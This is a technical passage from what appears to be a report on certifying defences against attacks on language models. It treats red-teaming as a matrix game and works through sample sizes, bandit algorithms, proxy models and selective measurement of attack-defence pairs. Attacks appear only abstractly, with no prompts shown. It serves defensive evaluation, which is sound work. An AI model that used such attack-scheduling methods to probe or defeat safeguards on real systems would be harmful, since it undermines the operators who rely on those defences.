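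However, the constants in the bound are too large to ignore. Zhang's algorithm works in phases, each of which halves the guaranteed gap. With the published settings and 95% confidence, the first phase lasts at least 4.8 million trials for a 2×2 matrix and at least 124 million for a 20×20 one. After that phase, the theorem guarantees a gap of at most 0.5 when payoffs are probabilities. The algorithm probably performs much better in practice, but a safety certificate can rely only on the proven bound.

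These convergence results also assume that both sides run the prescribed algorithm. The results are useful to an evaluator who trains attacks and defences against each other and wants to stop at the latest version, but not to the operator of a live system.

### Measuring the matrix directly

In a test bed, where successful attacks harm nobody, the evaluator can ignore regret and try to identify a good strategy in as few trials as possible, a problem known as pure exploration. The simplest method tries every cell equally often, solves the estimated matrix as if it were true, and deploys the resulting mixture x̂.

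Suppose every estimate is within 0.025 of the true payoff, and let V̂ be the value of the estimated matrix. Against every attack, x̂ has a payoff of at least V̂ on the estimated matrix, and so at least V̂ − 0.025 on the true matrix. The true value V is at most V̂ + 0.025, so x̂ is within 0.05 of optimal. The same argument for the attacker's side shows that the duality gap is also at most 0.05. If V̂ is 0.72, the evaluator can claim that x̂ stops at least 69.5% of attempts with any listed attack.

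Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of trials. For n yes/no outcomes, the chance that the average misses the true probability by more than 0.025 is at most 2·exp(−2n·0.025²). A 20×20 matrix has 400 cells, and for 95% confidence in all of them together we need

400 · 2·exp(−0.00125n) ≤ 0.05,

so n = log(16,000)/0.00125, or about 7,700 trials per cell and 3.1 million in all. Maiti and colleagues prove a general version of this result for noisier outcomes, which asks for four times as many trials.

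The table compares this with self-play, for a gap of 0.05.

| Method | 20×20 | 100×100 | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 3.1 million | 103 million | The run itself, 95% confidence |
| Exp3-IX on both sides | 2.7 million | 14 million | The run itself, 95% confidence |
| Tsallis-INF on both sides | 0.51 million | 2.6 million | Expected average strategies only |

Uniform sampling needs trials in proportion to the number of cells, while self-play needs them in proportion to the number of rows plus columns. At 20×20, self-play's larger constants nearly cancel that advantage. Uniform sampling also gives the evaluator an estimate of every cell, so it can recompute the best mixture without new trials if, for example, one of the defences is too expensive to run.

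### Can cleverer sampling do better?

The number of samples an evaluator needs depends on what they want to find. In their 2023 paper on sample complexity, Maiti and colleagues compare two targets for 2×2 games. The first is a pair of strategies whose payoff is within ε of the game's value V, and the second is a pair from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. The first can take far fewer samples. In the running example, if the defender's mixture is off by u and the attacker's by w, the payoff is 0.70 + 0.6uw, so two errors of 0.05 shift it by only 0.0015. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their formula for ε = 0.01 gives about 170 samples for the first target, compared with 10,000 for the usual 1/ε² rate.

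But the easy target is useless as a certificate. Defence 1 against an even split of attacks has a payoff of exactly 0.70, which meets the first target perfectly, yet Defence 1 guarantees only 0.50. The evaluator also doesn't learn V to within 0.01 from those 170 samples, because measuring the pair's payoff takes on the order of 10,000 further trials. For the second target, the one that matters for safety, Maiti and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed in a mixed 2×2 game grows as 1/ε², and that only the constant factor improves once ε is small compared with the structure of the matrix.

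When the game has a pure saddle point, the evaluator can save more. Only the cells in its row and column have to differ clearly from it, and the number of samples that any reliable method needs is of order

H₁ · log(1/δ), where H₁ is the sum of 1/gap² over those cells.

In a 20×20 game where all these gaps are 0.1, H₁ is 38 × 100 = 3,800, while a sum over the whole matrix would be about 40,000. Maiti and colleagues' algorithm for pure saddle points matches the H₁ limit up to logarithmic factors. It repeatedly finds a column in which many defences do badly and discards the worse half of the defences, then does the same for attacks.

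The constants in the algorithm's guarantee again make it look worse than uniform sampling. With the published sample sizes, adjusted for yes/no outcomes, a single halving step in this game takes about 2.5 million trials, while uniform sampling finds the same saddle point with about 770,000. But the algorithm did far better than Exp3-IX and Tsallis-INF in the published experiments, so these sample sizes are mostly due to conservative bounds in the proof.

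For general matrices with mixed saddle points, theorists know less. *Pure Exploration with Infinite Answers* (2025) includes the search for an approximate equilibrium in a class of problems with infinitely many correct answers, since any pair of mixtures with a small enough gap is correct. In *An LP-Based Approach for Bilinear Saddle Point Problem*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) give an algorithm for matrices of any size. The number of samples it needs grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², multiplied by the number of cells and by constants that depend on the unknown matrix. The algorithm removes actions one at a time and checks whether the value of the estimated game changes, which identifies the actions an equilibrium needs. It then solves for the mixture over those actions. However, ε limits the bias of the answer, meaning the error of its average over many runs. A single run can be much further off,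 as with the expected regret bounds, and Jiang and Zhang say that a high-probability guarantee would take several runs.

### Certifying a mixture is cheaper than finding one

Most of the 3.1 million trials serve to prove that no other mixture is much better. An evaluator who only wants a lower bound on how often one mixture stops attacks can skip those trials. They fix the mixture, draw a defence from it afresh for each trial, and test each of the 20 attacks separately. Only 20 probabilities are unknown, and the evaluator only needs to rule out overestimates. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes log(20/0.05)/(2 × 0.025²), or about 4,800 trials per attack and 96,000 in all. With 95% confidence, the mixture then stops every listed attack at least as often as the lowest rate observed for any of them, minus 0.025.

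An adaptive attacker gives a weaker certificate than a fixed mixture for the same number of trials. If the evaluator ran Exp3-IX for the 96,000 trials and applied the floor from the attacker's external regret, it would have to subtract about 0.12 from the average observed rate. Exp3-IX concentrates on the attacks that work, which helps a red team find weaknesses, but its regret bound, unlike the bound for a fixed mixture, has to cover defences that change during the test.

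The evaluator can find the mixture by any method, including one with no guarantee, but has to certify it on new trials. A mixture chosen because it looked best in earlier data will tend to look better in that data than it is, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for that selection.

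## How much does an imperfect proxy model help or hurt?

An evaluator who certifies a mixture on new trials can take that mixture from any source, including a proxy model. Solving the proxy's payoff matrix requires no trials on the real system, but the solution may be wrong for that system.

### Playing the proxy's saddle point

Let B be the proxy's payoff matrix, and suppose each of its entries is within τ of the corresponding entry in the true matrix A. The value of B can be up to τ below V, and the saddle-point mixture of B can guarantee up to τ less on A than on B. The mixture therefore guarantees at least V − 2τ on A, with the error counted twice, as it is for the estimated matrix in uniform sampling.

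*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) proves that if two games' payoffs differ by at most τ and the players use an equilibrium of one game in the other, no player can gain more than 2τ by deviating. This holds for any number of players. In a zero-sum game, the two sides' gains add up to at most 2τ. Unlike sampling error, τ doesn't shrink as the evaluator runs more trials, so the loss over T trials can reach 2τT.

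Suppose a proxy for the running example gets every entry right except one:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 (true payoff 0.5) |
| Defence 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

If the defender uses defence 1 with probability p, the proxy payoffs against the two attacks are 0.6 + 0.3p and 0.8 − 0.1p. Both equal 0.75 at p = 1/2. On the real system, this mixture stops 75% of attempts with attack 1 but only 65% with attack 2. The defender therefore guarantees a stop rate of 0.65 when it could have guaranteed 0.70, a difference of 500 attacks over 10,000 trials or 50,000 over a million. An evaluator without a proxy could have done as well by choosing between the defences with equal probability.

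Here τ is 0.2, so the bound allows a loss of 0.4 per trial, eight times the actual loss. But the bound can't be improved in general. Suppose there is one attack, which two defences stop with probabilities 0.50 and 0.69. A proxy with τ = 0.1 could put these at 0.60 and 0.59. The evaluator would then choose the worse defence and lose 0.19 per trial, just under the bound of 0.2. Errors that all go the same way do less harm. If every entry in the proxy is 0.1 too high, its saddle-point mixture is still correct and only the value is wrong.

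The older model version described earlier, with rows (0.85, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.75), has τ = 0.10. Its saddle-point strategy uses defence 1 with probability 0.375, which guarantees 0.6875 on the real system. This strategy loses 125 attacks over 10,000 trials, compared with a bound of 567 for a defender who learns from scratch with Tsallis-INF. Its loss grows linearly and exceeds the Tsallis-INF bound only after about 205,000 trials.

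However, an evaluator who knows only that τ is at most 0.10 can't rule out a loss of 0.2 per trial. This worst-case loss is lower than the Tsallis-INF bound for only about the first 800 trials in a 2×2 game and about the first 8,000 in a 20×20 game. A proxy is most useful when the matrix is large and the test is short.

### Adding proxy data to real trials

*Leveraging (Biased) Information* (Cheung and Lyu, 2024) studies a bandit learner who starts with biased data and knows a bound on the bias, which plays the role of τ. The algorithm, MIN-UCB, computes two optimistic estimates for each option. The first is the ordinary UCB estimate from real trials. The second pools real and proxy outcomes, adds a smaller bonus because the sample is larger, and then adds τ times the proxy's share of the pool. If τ is a valid bound, both estimates are very likely to be at least the true payoff, so the algorithm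 can use the smaller one for each option. It then plays the option for which this smaller estimate is highest.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and a defence has 10,000 proxy outcomes and 100 real ones. With 95% Hoeffding margins, which are narrower than the paper's, the bonus is 0.136 using only the real outcomes and 0.063 using the pooled data. With 1,000 real outcomes, the two figures are 0.043 and 0.058, so the proxy no longer helps.

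How much a proxy outcome is worth also depends on the direction of the error. Let Δ be the gap between an option and the best one, and let

ω = τ + (proxy average − true payoff).

In the bound, each proxy outcome replaces (1 − ω/Δ)² real trials of that option if ω is below Δ, and none otherwise. Suppose attackers use only attack 2, so that defence 1 is worse than defence 2 by 0.3:

| Proxy payoff for defence 1 (true payoff 0.5) | τ | ω | Real trials replaced by each proxy outcome |
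|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1/9 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

A proxy that underrates a bad defence helps the algorithm drop it sooner. With the faulty proxy from the first example, even unlimited data would not help here. Cheung and Lyu prove a nearly matching lower bound, so no algorithm could do much better. They also show that, in the worst case over all payoffs, the data improve the √T rate only if τ is smaller than about √(K/T) for K options. With 20 defences, this threshold is about 0.045 for 10,000 trials and 0.0045 for a million.

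The algorithm must be given τ. The same proxy data, favouring option 1, can arise in two situations. In the first, the proxy is right and option 1 is better by T^(−1/4), or 0.1 at 10,000 trials. In the second, option 2 is slightly better on the real system. An algorithm that improves substantially on UCB in the first situation must rarely try option 2, so it can't detect the second, where its regret grows at least as fast as T^(3/4). For the same reason, it can't safely learn τ from its real trials. More proxy data wouldn't help, because the data are the same in both situations.

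An invalid τ can greatly increase regret. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* that it is unclear whether MIN-UCB's regret per trial still vanishes in that case. A simple example shows that it need not. Suppose attackers use only attack 2, and the proxy is an old version in which defence 2 stopped 40% of these attacks. The developer has since improved defence 2 to 80%, but the evaluator sets τ at 0.05. With enough proxy data, the estimate for defence 2 stays near 0.45. Defence 1 stops 50%, so the algorithm keeps using it and stops 3,000 fewer attacks over 10,000 trials than defence 2 would. It almost never tries defence 2, so it doesn't collect the data that would expose the mistake.

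In Cheung and Lyu's simulations, which used four options and valid limits, MIN-UCB beat plain UCB when the limit was tight and matched it when the limit was loose. Algorithms that always used the old data did worse with loose limits.

An evaluator can sometimes derive limits on the true payoffs from how the data was collected. Huang and Wu (2024), in *Robustly Improving Bandit Algorithms with Confounded and Selection Biased Offline Data*, use a causal graph to compute lower and upper limits on each option's true payoff, which the bandit algorithm then uses to avoid poor options. The limits are reliable only if the graph is accurate. This method could suit an operator whose old logs contain only conversations that a filter flagged.

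Other researchers have extended the method, but they still need a limit on the bias. *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to Thompson sampling, where a strongly biased prior can otherwise make regret grow in proportion to T. The algorithm scores each option by the median of three values, which are a draw based on real data, a draw based on pooled data and the average of the real data, so a badly biased pooled draw usually doesn't determine the score. The paper lists earlier extensions to linear bandits and several other problems, none of them a game. *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026) extends MIN-UCB to a single agent that makes a sequence of decisions.

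### When correlation matters more than accuracy

Ji and colleagues avoid the need for τ by running the proxy on the same cases as the real system. Suppose an evaluator sends 100 prompts from one attack family to the target, which stops 54 of them. The proxy stops 80 of the same 100 prompts, and 88% of 10,000 other prompts from the same generator. The 100 prompts were evidently harder than average, so the evaluator should raise the estimate for the target:

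estimate = real average − λ × (proxy average on the same prompts − proxy average on the large pool).

The factor λ comes from a regression of real outcomes on proxy outcomes. If λ is 0.7, the estimate is 0.54 + 0.7 × 0.08, or about 0.60. The proxy overrates the defence by almost 0.3, but this bias appears in both of its averages and cancels.

With a large pool, the variance of the estimate after n real trials is about

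(1 − ρ²)σ²/n,

where σ² is the variance of a single real outcome and ρ is the correlation between real and proxy outcomes on the same prompt. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the trials needed for a given precision, and a correlation of 0.9 saves 81%.

An accurate proxy's outcomes can be uncorrelated with the target's. Suppose the proxy is an exact copy of the target, and every prompt in a family succeeds with probability 0.5, independently on each run. The copy has τ = 0, so MIN-UCB could treat its outcomes as real ones. But whether a prompt works on the copy doesn't help predict whether it will work on the target in a particular run, so ρ = 0 and the correlation-based method gains nothing. That method helps only to the extent that some prompts are reliably more likely to succeed than others.

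The resulting bandit algorithm, MLA-UCB, has about 1 − ρ² times the regret of ordinary UCB when the gaps between options are small. Ji and colleagues prove that no reliable algorithm can do better in the long run. In simulations with five options and 1,000 rounds, regret fell roughly linearly as ρ² rose. When a linear model produced nearly useless predictions (ρ² = 0.002), the algorithm did about as well as ordinary UCB.

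The main theorem assumes normally distributed outcomes, but red-teaming outcomes are usually yes or no. A second theorem covers other distributions if each decision applies to a large batch of cases. For T decisions, it requires at least 8(log T)⁴ cases per batch, which is about 18,000 when T is 1,000. The simulations still showed gains with batches of 100, so this requirement is probably much stricter than necessary.

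The method also requires the pool to come from the same distribution as the real prompts. In a test bed, the evaluator can ensure this by using one generator for both. On a live system, outsiders write the prompts and can change their style at any time. If they do, the correction adds its own bias.

### Predicting entries from a fitted model

A proxy can also be a predictor fitted to the cells that the evaluator has already measured, as in the network-security method of Lanier and colleagues. The simplest such predictor is linear. It describes each option by d numerical features and predicts the payoff as a weighted sum of them. Let ε be the largest error that remains under the best possible weights. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) bounds a single player's regret over T trials with K options by

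C(√(dT log(TK)) + εT√d log T),

where C is a constant. The first term grows only slowly with the number of options, which is the attraction of a linear model. The second term grows in proportion to T, or faster, and more trials don't remove it.

The factor √d arises because the learner has to extrapolate. Even with a well-chosen set of measured options and no noise, errors of ε on those options can shift a prediction elsewhere by up to 2ε√d. With ten features and ε = 0.05, the shift can reach about 0.32. A model that could fit every cell to within 0.05 may therefore have a much larger τ as a proxy once the evaluator has fitted it to a few cells.

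No algorithm can avoid this floor in general. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) proves that, for some sets of features, every algorithm loses on the order of ε√d per trial on at least one problem. With the numbers above, ε√d is 0.16.

The floor applies when there are too many options to try. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) considers models whose error exceeds roughly Δ/√d, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best option and any other. In the worst case, the learner loses at least Δ per trial until it has run about as many trials as there are options. After that, an ordinary bandit algorithm that ignores the features does about as well as any other.

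*Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) sketches a more favourable case, where regret grows only logarithmically because the model's error for each option is less than half of that option's gap. This condition would be hard to meet in a game. In the running example, both defences stop 70% of attempts when the attacker plays its saddle-point mixture, so both gaps are zero and the model's average error against that mixture would also have to be zero. Kernel methods such as Gaussian processes, which predict payoffs from the similarity between options, have the same problem. The paper's sketch for them assumes that the true payoffs fit the kernel, so it gives no floor when they don't.

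### What carries over to matrix games

The regret guarantees for biased data, surrogate rewards and misspecified models are all proved for a single player with no opponent, but the UCB algorithm of O'Donoghue and colleagues can be adapted to use a proxy with known τ in a matrix game. The result below is derived from their proof and is not a published theorem.

For each cell, the real trials give a confidence interval around the observed average, and the proxy gives the interval from B_ij − τ to B_ij + τ. If both intervals contain the true payoff, so does their intersection. The defender can therefore use the smaller upper endpoint as its optimistic estimate and solve the resulting matrix as before.

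The regret proof needs only two facts about the estimates. They must be at least the true payoffs, and we must be able to bound the overestimate in the cell that the players land on. With the proxy, this overestimate is at most 2τ, and also at most twice the usual bonus. Adding up over T trials, with the corrected constant for yes/no outcomes, gives

Nash regret ≤ 1 + min{2√2 · √(mkT log(2mkT²)), 2τT}.

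For a 20×20 matrix, 10,000 trials and τ = 0.1, the bound falls from a vacuous 2.8 per trial to 0.2. The regret per trial still shrinks towards zero in the long run, unlike the loss from always playing the proxy's mixture. But the √T term becomes the smaller of the two only after about 2.9 million trials for the 20×20 matrix, or about 17,000 for a 2×2 matrix.

The proxy may help most with attacks that outsiders are holding back. Earlier, a UCB defender had 2,500 trials of each defence against attack 2 but only 100 against attack 1, and it relied on defence 2 alone. With the older model version as a proxy and τ = 0.1, its optimistic matrix becomes:

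| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | min(1.54, 0.95) = 0.95 | min(0.63, 0.70) = 0.63 |
| Defence 2 | min(1.24, 0.70) = 0.70 | min(0.93, 0.85) = 0.85 |

The best mixture for this matrix uses defence 1 about 32% of the time, close to the correct one third. It guarantees 0.696 on the real system, compared with 0.60 for defence 2 alone.

The evaluator can also solve the matrix of the intervals' lower ends, and the resulting mixture guarantees at least that matrix's value. With no real trials, the older version guarantees 0.594, provided that τ is valid. If τ is too small, a cap can lie below a true payoff, and the defender may never try the cell that would reveal this. If the two intervals for a cell don't overlap, something is wrong, most likely τ, and the evaluator should stop using the proxy for that cell.

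Surrogate rewards should carry over similarly in a test bed. If the evaluator can construct a valid confidence interval from the corrected estimate, each bonus is multiplied by about √(1 − ρ²), and so is the √T bound. This is a smaller reduction than the factor of 1 − ρ² in the single-player theorem. With ρ² = 0.15, the bound falls by about 8%.

### The nearest published results for games

*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gives a bandit algorithm that starts from a chosen mixture and ends up at most one point behind it in expectation, whatever the opponent does. If the mixture gives every action a probability of at least δ, the algorithm's external regret is also at most of order √T/δ, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm initially plays the mixture almost all the time and gives a small weight to a learning algorithm. Whenever the estimated losses show that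 the mixture is doing badly, it restarts the learner and doubles the learner's weight, which may eventually reach 1.

The paper starts from the game's true saddle-point mixture, but the theorem allows any mixture that meets the condition, including a proxy's saddle point. With the older version's mixture, (0.375, 0.625), Nash regret over 10,000 trials would be at most 126 attacks. The algorithm doesn't need to know τ, because a mixture that uses every defence keeps producing real data on each one. Müller and colleagues note that a similar guarantee is impossible when the starting strategy is a single action.

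The √T/δ part of the guarantee is weak over 10,000 trials. With the published settings, the proof allows nearly 6,000 extra successful attacks, more than the defender could lose in the running example. Large matrices also pose a problem, because a saddle-point mixture often gives most defences zero probability. Müller and colleagues suggest running the algorithm only on the actions the mixture uses. With a proxy, the defender would then never try a defence the proxy had wrongly ruled out.

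*Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Nash Equilibria with Black-Box Utilities* (Zhang, Simeone and Poor, 2025) directly combines approximate payoff measurements, which use less of the budget, with fully accurate ones. A central optimiser chooses every player's action, explores with the approximations and then checks its current solution at full accuracy. If the payoffs follow a Gaussian-process model, its regret per unit of budget approaches zero as the budget grows. But the method looks for approximate equilibria in which no player randomises. In the running example, the best of these is defence 2 against attack 2, where the attacker could still gain 0.2 by switching.

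### How well do surrogate models predict the target?

There is little evidence on how closely payoffs on one language model match those on another. Ji and colleagues tested their method on choosing between GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, proprietary models that newer ones have since replaced. The models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 exam and textbook questions, and the surrogate was the open model Llama 3.1 70B. The average ρ² between its results and those of the proprietary models was 0.1457, and regret fell roughly in proportion. At that level, an evaluator who would otherwise need 100,000 real trials for a given precision would need about 85,000.

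This result may not apply to attacks. Two models can fail the same exam questions because the questions are hard, but whether a jailbreak works may depend on how a developer trained one particular model to refuse. The correlation also doesn't give a value for τ, because it ignores differences in average performance. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* found that defences change some attacks' success rates far more than others, so a proxy that is accurate under one defence could be badly wrong under another.

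An evaluator can't establish τ, the largest error anywhere in the matrix, by comparing the proxy with the target on a sample of cells. Suppose the proxy is accurate to within 0.1 in all of 59 randomly chosen cells. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that the proxy is that accurate in at least 95% of cells, but in a 20×20 matrix, up to 20 cells could still have larger errors. Ruling these out would require measuring every cell, which would make the proxy unnecessary. However, errors matter less in cells that the opponent rarely plays.

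A safety certificate based on new trials of the chosen mixture doesn't depend on τ, but it needs a reliable judge. With the faulty proxy in the first example, those trials would show that the mixture stops about 65% of attempts with attack 2, not the predicted 75%.

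## Which entries of the payoff matrix have to be measured on the real system?

A proxy's errors matter less for pairs of strategies that the players rarely use, so Lanier and colleagues measure only the entries most likely to change the answer and predict the rest. In a 20×20 game where each side's saddle-point mixture uses three strategies, only 111 of the 400 entries affect what either player could gain by switching, but the evaluator doesn't know in advance which ones.

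### Games known only through simulation

The method belongs to empirical game-theoretic analysis, which studies games that are too complicated to write down but can be simulated. An analyst lists some strategies, runs the simulator on combinations of them, and solves the game whose payoffs are the average results. The ten-by-ten table of tactics for wasting phone scammers' time was one such game. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, trace the approach to work on auctions and supply chains around 2001. They warn that the simulator may be inaccurate, that the list usually leaves out most possible strategies, and that the averages are noisy.

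The list can grow as the analysis goes on. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced a loop for this called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. For an evaluator, it would work like this:

1. Estimate the payoff of every pair of defence and attack on the current lists.
2. Solve the resulting matrix for a saddle point.
3. Train a new defence to do as well as possible against the attacker's mixture, and a new attack to do as well as possible against the defender's. Add both to the lists and start again.

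The loop stops when neither new strategy improves on the current mixtures. Solving the matrix takes milliseconds, and each training step is a single run of limited length. Most of the work is in the first step, because every pair needs many trials. With 20 strategies per side and 100 trials per pair, the evaluator must run 40,000 trials. Adding one strategy to each side then creates 41 new entries, which need 4,100 more trials, and the number of new trials grows each round.

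For an evaluator, measuring an entry would mean attacking the target model instead of running a simulator.

### Which errors can hurt

In this setting, a player's regret is what it could gain per trial by changing only its own strategy. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, proved the 2τ limit on this regret for payoffs estimated from samples.

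This bound can require a lot of data. Tuyls and colleagues compared three versions of the Go program AlphaGo, with between 63 and 133 games for each pair. They could conclude only with 78% confidence that the estimated equilibrium was within 0.30 of a true one, in units of win probability. For a small poker game, they calculated that keeping the error in every entry to at most 0.05 with 95% confidence would take 886,000 samples per entry. That number is large largely because payoffs in the game range from −13 to 13. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the same calculation gives about 1,300 samples per entry.

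Lanier and colleagues replace τ with errors weighted by how often the opponent uses each strategy. Let E be the matrix of errors, estimated payoff minus true payoff, and let x̂ and ŷ be the defender's and attacker's mixtures at the saddle point of the estimated matrix. On that matrix, no defence beats x̂ against ŷ. A defence i can therefore beat x̂ on the true matrix only if the estimates underrate i or overrate x̂, which gives

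defender's regret ≤ max over i of (−Eŷ)_i + x̂ᵀEŷ.

This is the signed bound. Ignoring the signs of the errors gives a looser bound with two terms. Replacing those two terms with twice the larger one loosens it further, and then replacing the weighted average with the largest single error gives the 2τ bound again.

The faulty proxy from the running example puts defence 1's payoff against attack 2 at 0.7 instead of 0.5 and gets every other entry right. Its saddle point is (1/2, 1/2) for the defender and (1/4, 3/4) for the attacker. Against this attacker mixture, the proxy's average error is 3/4 × 0.2 = 0.15 for defence 1 and half that, 0.075, for the defender's mixture.

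| Bound on the defender's regret | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 0 + 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Two-term | 0.15 + 0.075 | 0.225 |
| Weighted by the opponent's strategy | 2 × 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Twice the largest error | 2 × 0.2 | 0.40 |

The true regret is 0.075. Against the attacker's mixture, defence 2 stops 75% of attempts, and the defender's mixture stops 67.5%. The signed bound is exact here because the proxy doesn't underrate any defence.

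This regret differs from the defender's loss against an attacker who responds optimally. The mixture guarantees 0.65, which is 0.05 below the value of the game. That shortfall is at most the duality gap, which is the sum of the defender's regret and the attacker's regret of 0.025, or 0.10 in total. Lanier and colleagues report the larger of the two regrets, which they call exploitability. An evaluator who wants a lower bound on the defender's payoff may therefore have to subtract up to twice that number.

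The bounds were checked on 240 runs with three artificial games whose true payoffs were known. Every bound held once a small term was added for the solver's inaccuracy. The signed bound was on average a quarter of the bound from Tuyls and colleagues, and its median value was 2.3 times the true exploitability, compared with 11.4 times for the older bound.

### How many entries matter

Suppose we add a third defence and a third attack to the running example, and nobody has tried them against each other:

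| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Defence 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Defence 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | ? |

The old saddle point still holds. The defender's mixture (1/3, 2/3) stops 87% of attempts with attack 3, so the attacker has no reason to switch to it. Against an even split of attacks 1 and 2, defence 3 stops only 55% of attempts, so the defender has no reason to use defence 3. The missing entry, for defence 3 against attack 3, could be anything from 0 to 1 without changing this, because it affects the payoff only if both players switch at once.

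In general, the evaluator has to measure every defence against each attack in the attacker's mixture, and every attack against each defence in the defender's mixture. With m defences and k attacks, of which the mixtures use a and b, the number of entries is

mb + ka − ab,

where the last term avoids counting the overlap twice. This gives 8 of the 9 entries above. For a 20×20 game with three strategies in each mixture, it gives 60 + 60 − 9 = 111. If the evaluator measures all of these, errors in the other 289 entries have no effect on either player's regret. If each mixture uses all 20 strategies, the formula gives 400 and there is nothing to save.

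The 60 entries in the defender's rows show how well its mixture does against every listed attack, which is all a safety floor requires. The other 51 entries in the set show whether another defence would do better.

When the evaluator has measured only part of the set, the effect of a prediction error on regret depends on how much weight the opponent's mixture puts on that entry. If predicted entries are off by at most 0.3 and the opponent puts at most a tenth of its weight on them, they add at most 2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.06 to the regret bound, compared with 0.6 under the older bound.

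The formula uses the estimated matrix's mixtures, which change as measurements come in. Lanier and colleagues therefore have the evaluator solve the estimated matrix, measure whatever is missing from the required rows and columns, and repeat until nothing is missing. This procedure takes at most m + k rounds and never measures more than the whole matrix, but a strategy can enter a mixture, trigger a row or column of measurements, and drop out again.

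Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Algorithm to Find all Nash Equilibria*, study how many matrix entries an evaluator must read to find the saddle point when one reading reveals an entry exactly. For an n×n matrix, let s be the number of saddle-point strategies on the side that has more of them. They prove that any algorithm that finds every saddle point must read at least (n − 1)(s + 1)/2 entries on average on some matrix, which is 38 for n = 20 and s = 3. Their algorithm reads on the order of ns⁵ entries, ignoring logarithms. For s = 3, that is less than the whole matrix only once n exceeds about 243. For matrices of the size an evaluator is likely to have, there is therefore a wide gap between the number of readings known to be necessary and the number proven to be enough.

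### A certificate from measured entries

The four bounds can't serve as certificates because computing them requires the true matrix. Lanier and colleagues also give a certificate that the evaluator can compute. After solving the game, the evaluator replaces every unmeasured entry with the best possible payoff for the player who might switch, then calculates how much that player could gain by switching.

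Suppose in the example above that nobody had tried defence 3 against attack 2 either. Setting that entry to 1 makes defence 3 stop 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 75% of attempts against the attacker's even split. The defender's regret is then at most 0.05, plus a margin for noise. Measuring the entry and finding 0.6 would remove the 0.05 from this bound. The certificate also requires the evaluator to have measured every pair that the two mixtures use.

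Reducing the margin for noise takes many simulator runs. With four runs per entry, the margin was 0.48 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. In the experiments, the certificate averaged about 0.94 on two of the artificial games and 0.52 on the third, although the true exploitability averaged between 0.017 and 0.062. Some of the excess arose because the estimated mixtures used strategies that the true ones didn't, so some unmeasured entries still mattered. Lanier and colleagues calculate that, on a 21×21 game where only 80 entries matter, a certificate of 0.25 would take 16 runs per entry, and one of 0.05 would take 408, or 32,640 runs in all.

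The analysis assumed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A yes/no outcome can have a standard deviation of 0.5, which multiplies the number of trials by about 25. For a 20×20 matrix, the formula then requires about 10,400 trials per entry to reach a margin of 0.05. Measuring 111 entries would take 1.2 million trials, compared with 3.1 million for sampling the whole matrix uniformly. This reduction is smaller than the ratio of 111 to 400 suggests, because the formula has to allow for an evaluator who chooses what to measure based on earlier results. There is no reduction if the search ends up giving 10,400 trials to each of about 300 entries.

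No single bound in Lanier and colleagues' paper is both tighter than the standard one and computable without the true payoffs. Their conclusion nevertheless attributes both properties to the bounds, and puts the improvement in tightness at a factor of four to six. The tight bounds contain the true payoffs, and the only bound an evaluator can compute without them is loose.

### Choosing what to measure

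Their method for spending a limited budget is Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling, or RWPS. It fits inside the PSRO loop and replaces the step that measures every pair:

1. Describe each strategy by a list of numbers. This can be a summary of how the strategy behaves in a fixed set of test situations, or just a label that tells it apart from the others.
2. Train three small neural networks to predict payoffs from these descriptions, using every entry measured so far, including those from earlier rounds of the loop. Their average is the prediction for an unmeasured entry, and their disagreement is its uncertainty.
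3. Draw 32 random versions of the game, each with 80% of the strategies and with predicted payoffs varied according to their uncertainty. Solve each version, average each player's mixtures, and blend the result with 25% of a uniform mixture.
4. Score each unmeasured entry by multiplying the defence's weight, the attack's weight and the uncertainty.
5. Measure the entry with the highest score, except that with probability 0.15 the choice is random.

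The networks retrain after each batch of measurements. When the budget runs out, the solver receives a full matrix, with measured values where they exist and predictions elsewhere.

The uniform blend in step 3 keeps some weight on strategies that all 32 versions leave out, in case all of them are wrong, but this safeguard is weak. With 20 strategies per side, a defence that no version uses has a weight of 0.25/20 = 0.0125. Its entry against an attack of weight 0.3 scores 24 times lower than the entry for a defence of weight 0.3 with the same uncertainty. But if the attack is in the final mixture, that entry is one of the 111, and measuring it could reveal a better defence. Lanier and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't target the set of entries their theorem requires, and leave a better score to future work.

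### Why some measurements have to be random

Suppose two attacks have identical descriptions, perhaps because they behave alike in every test situation. The evaluator has measured the first many times and found it weak. The second would beat every defence, but nobody has tried it. The networks all predict that it is weak too, so its score is low.

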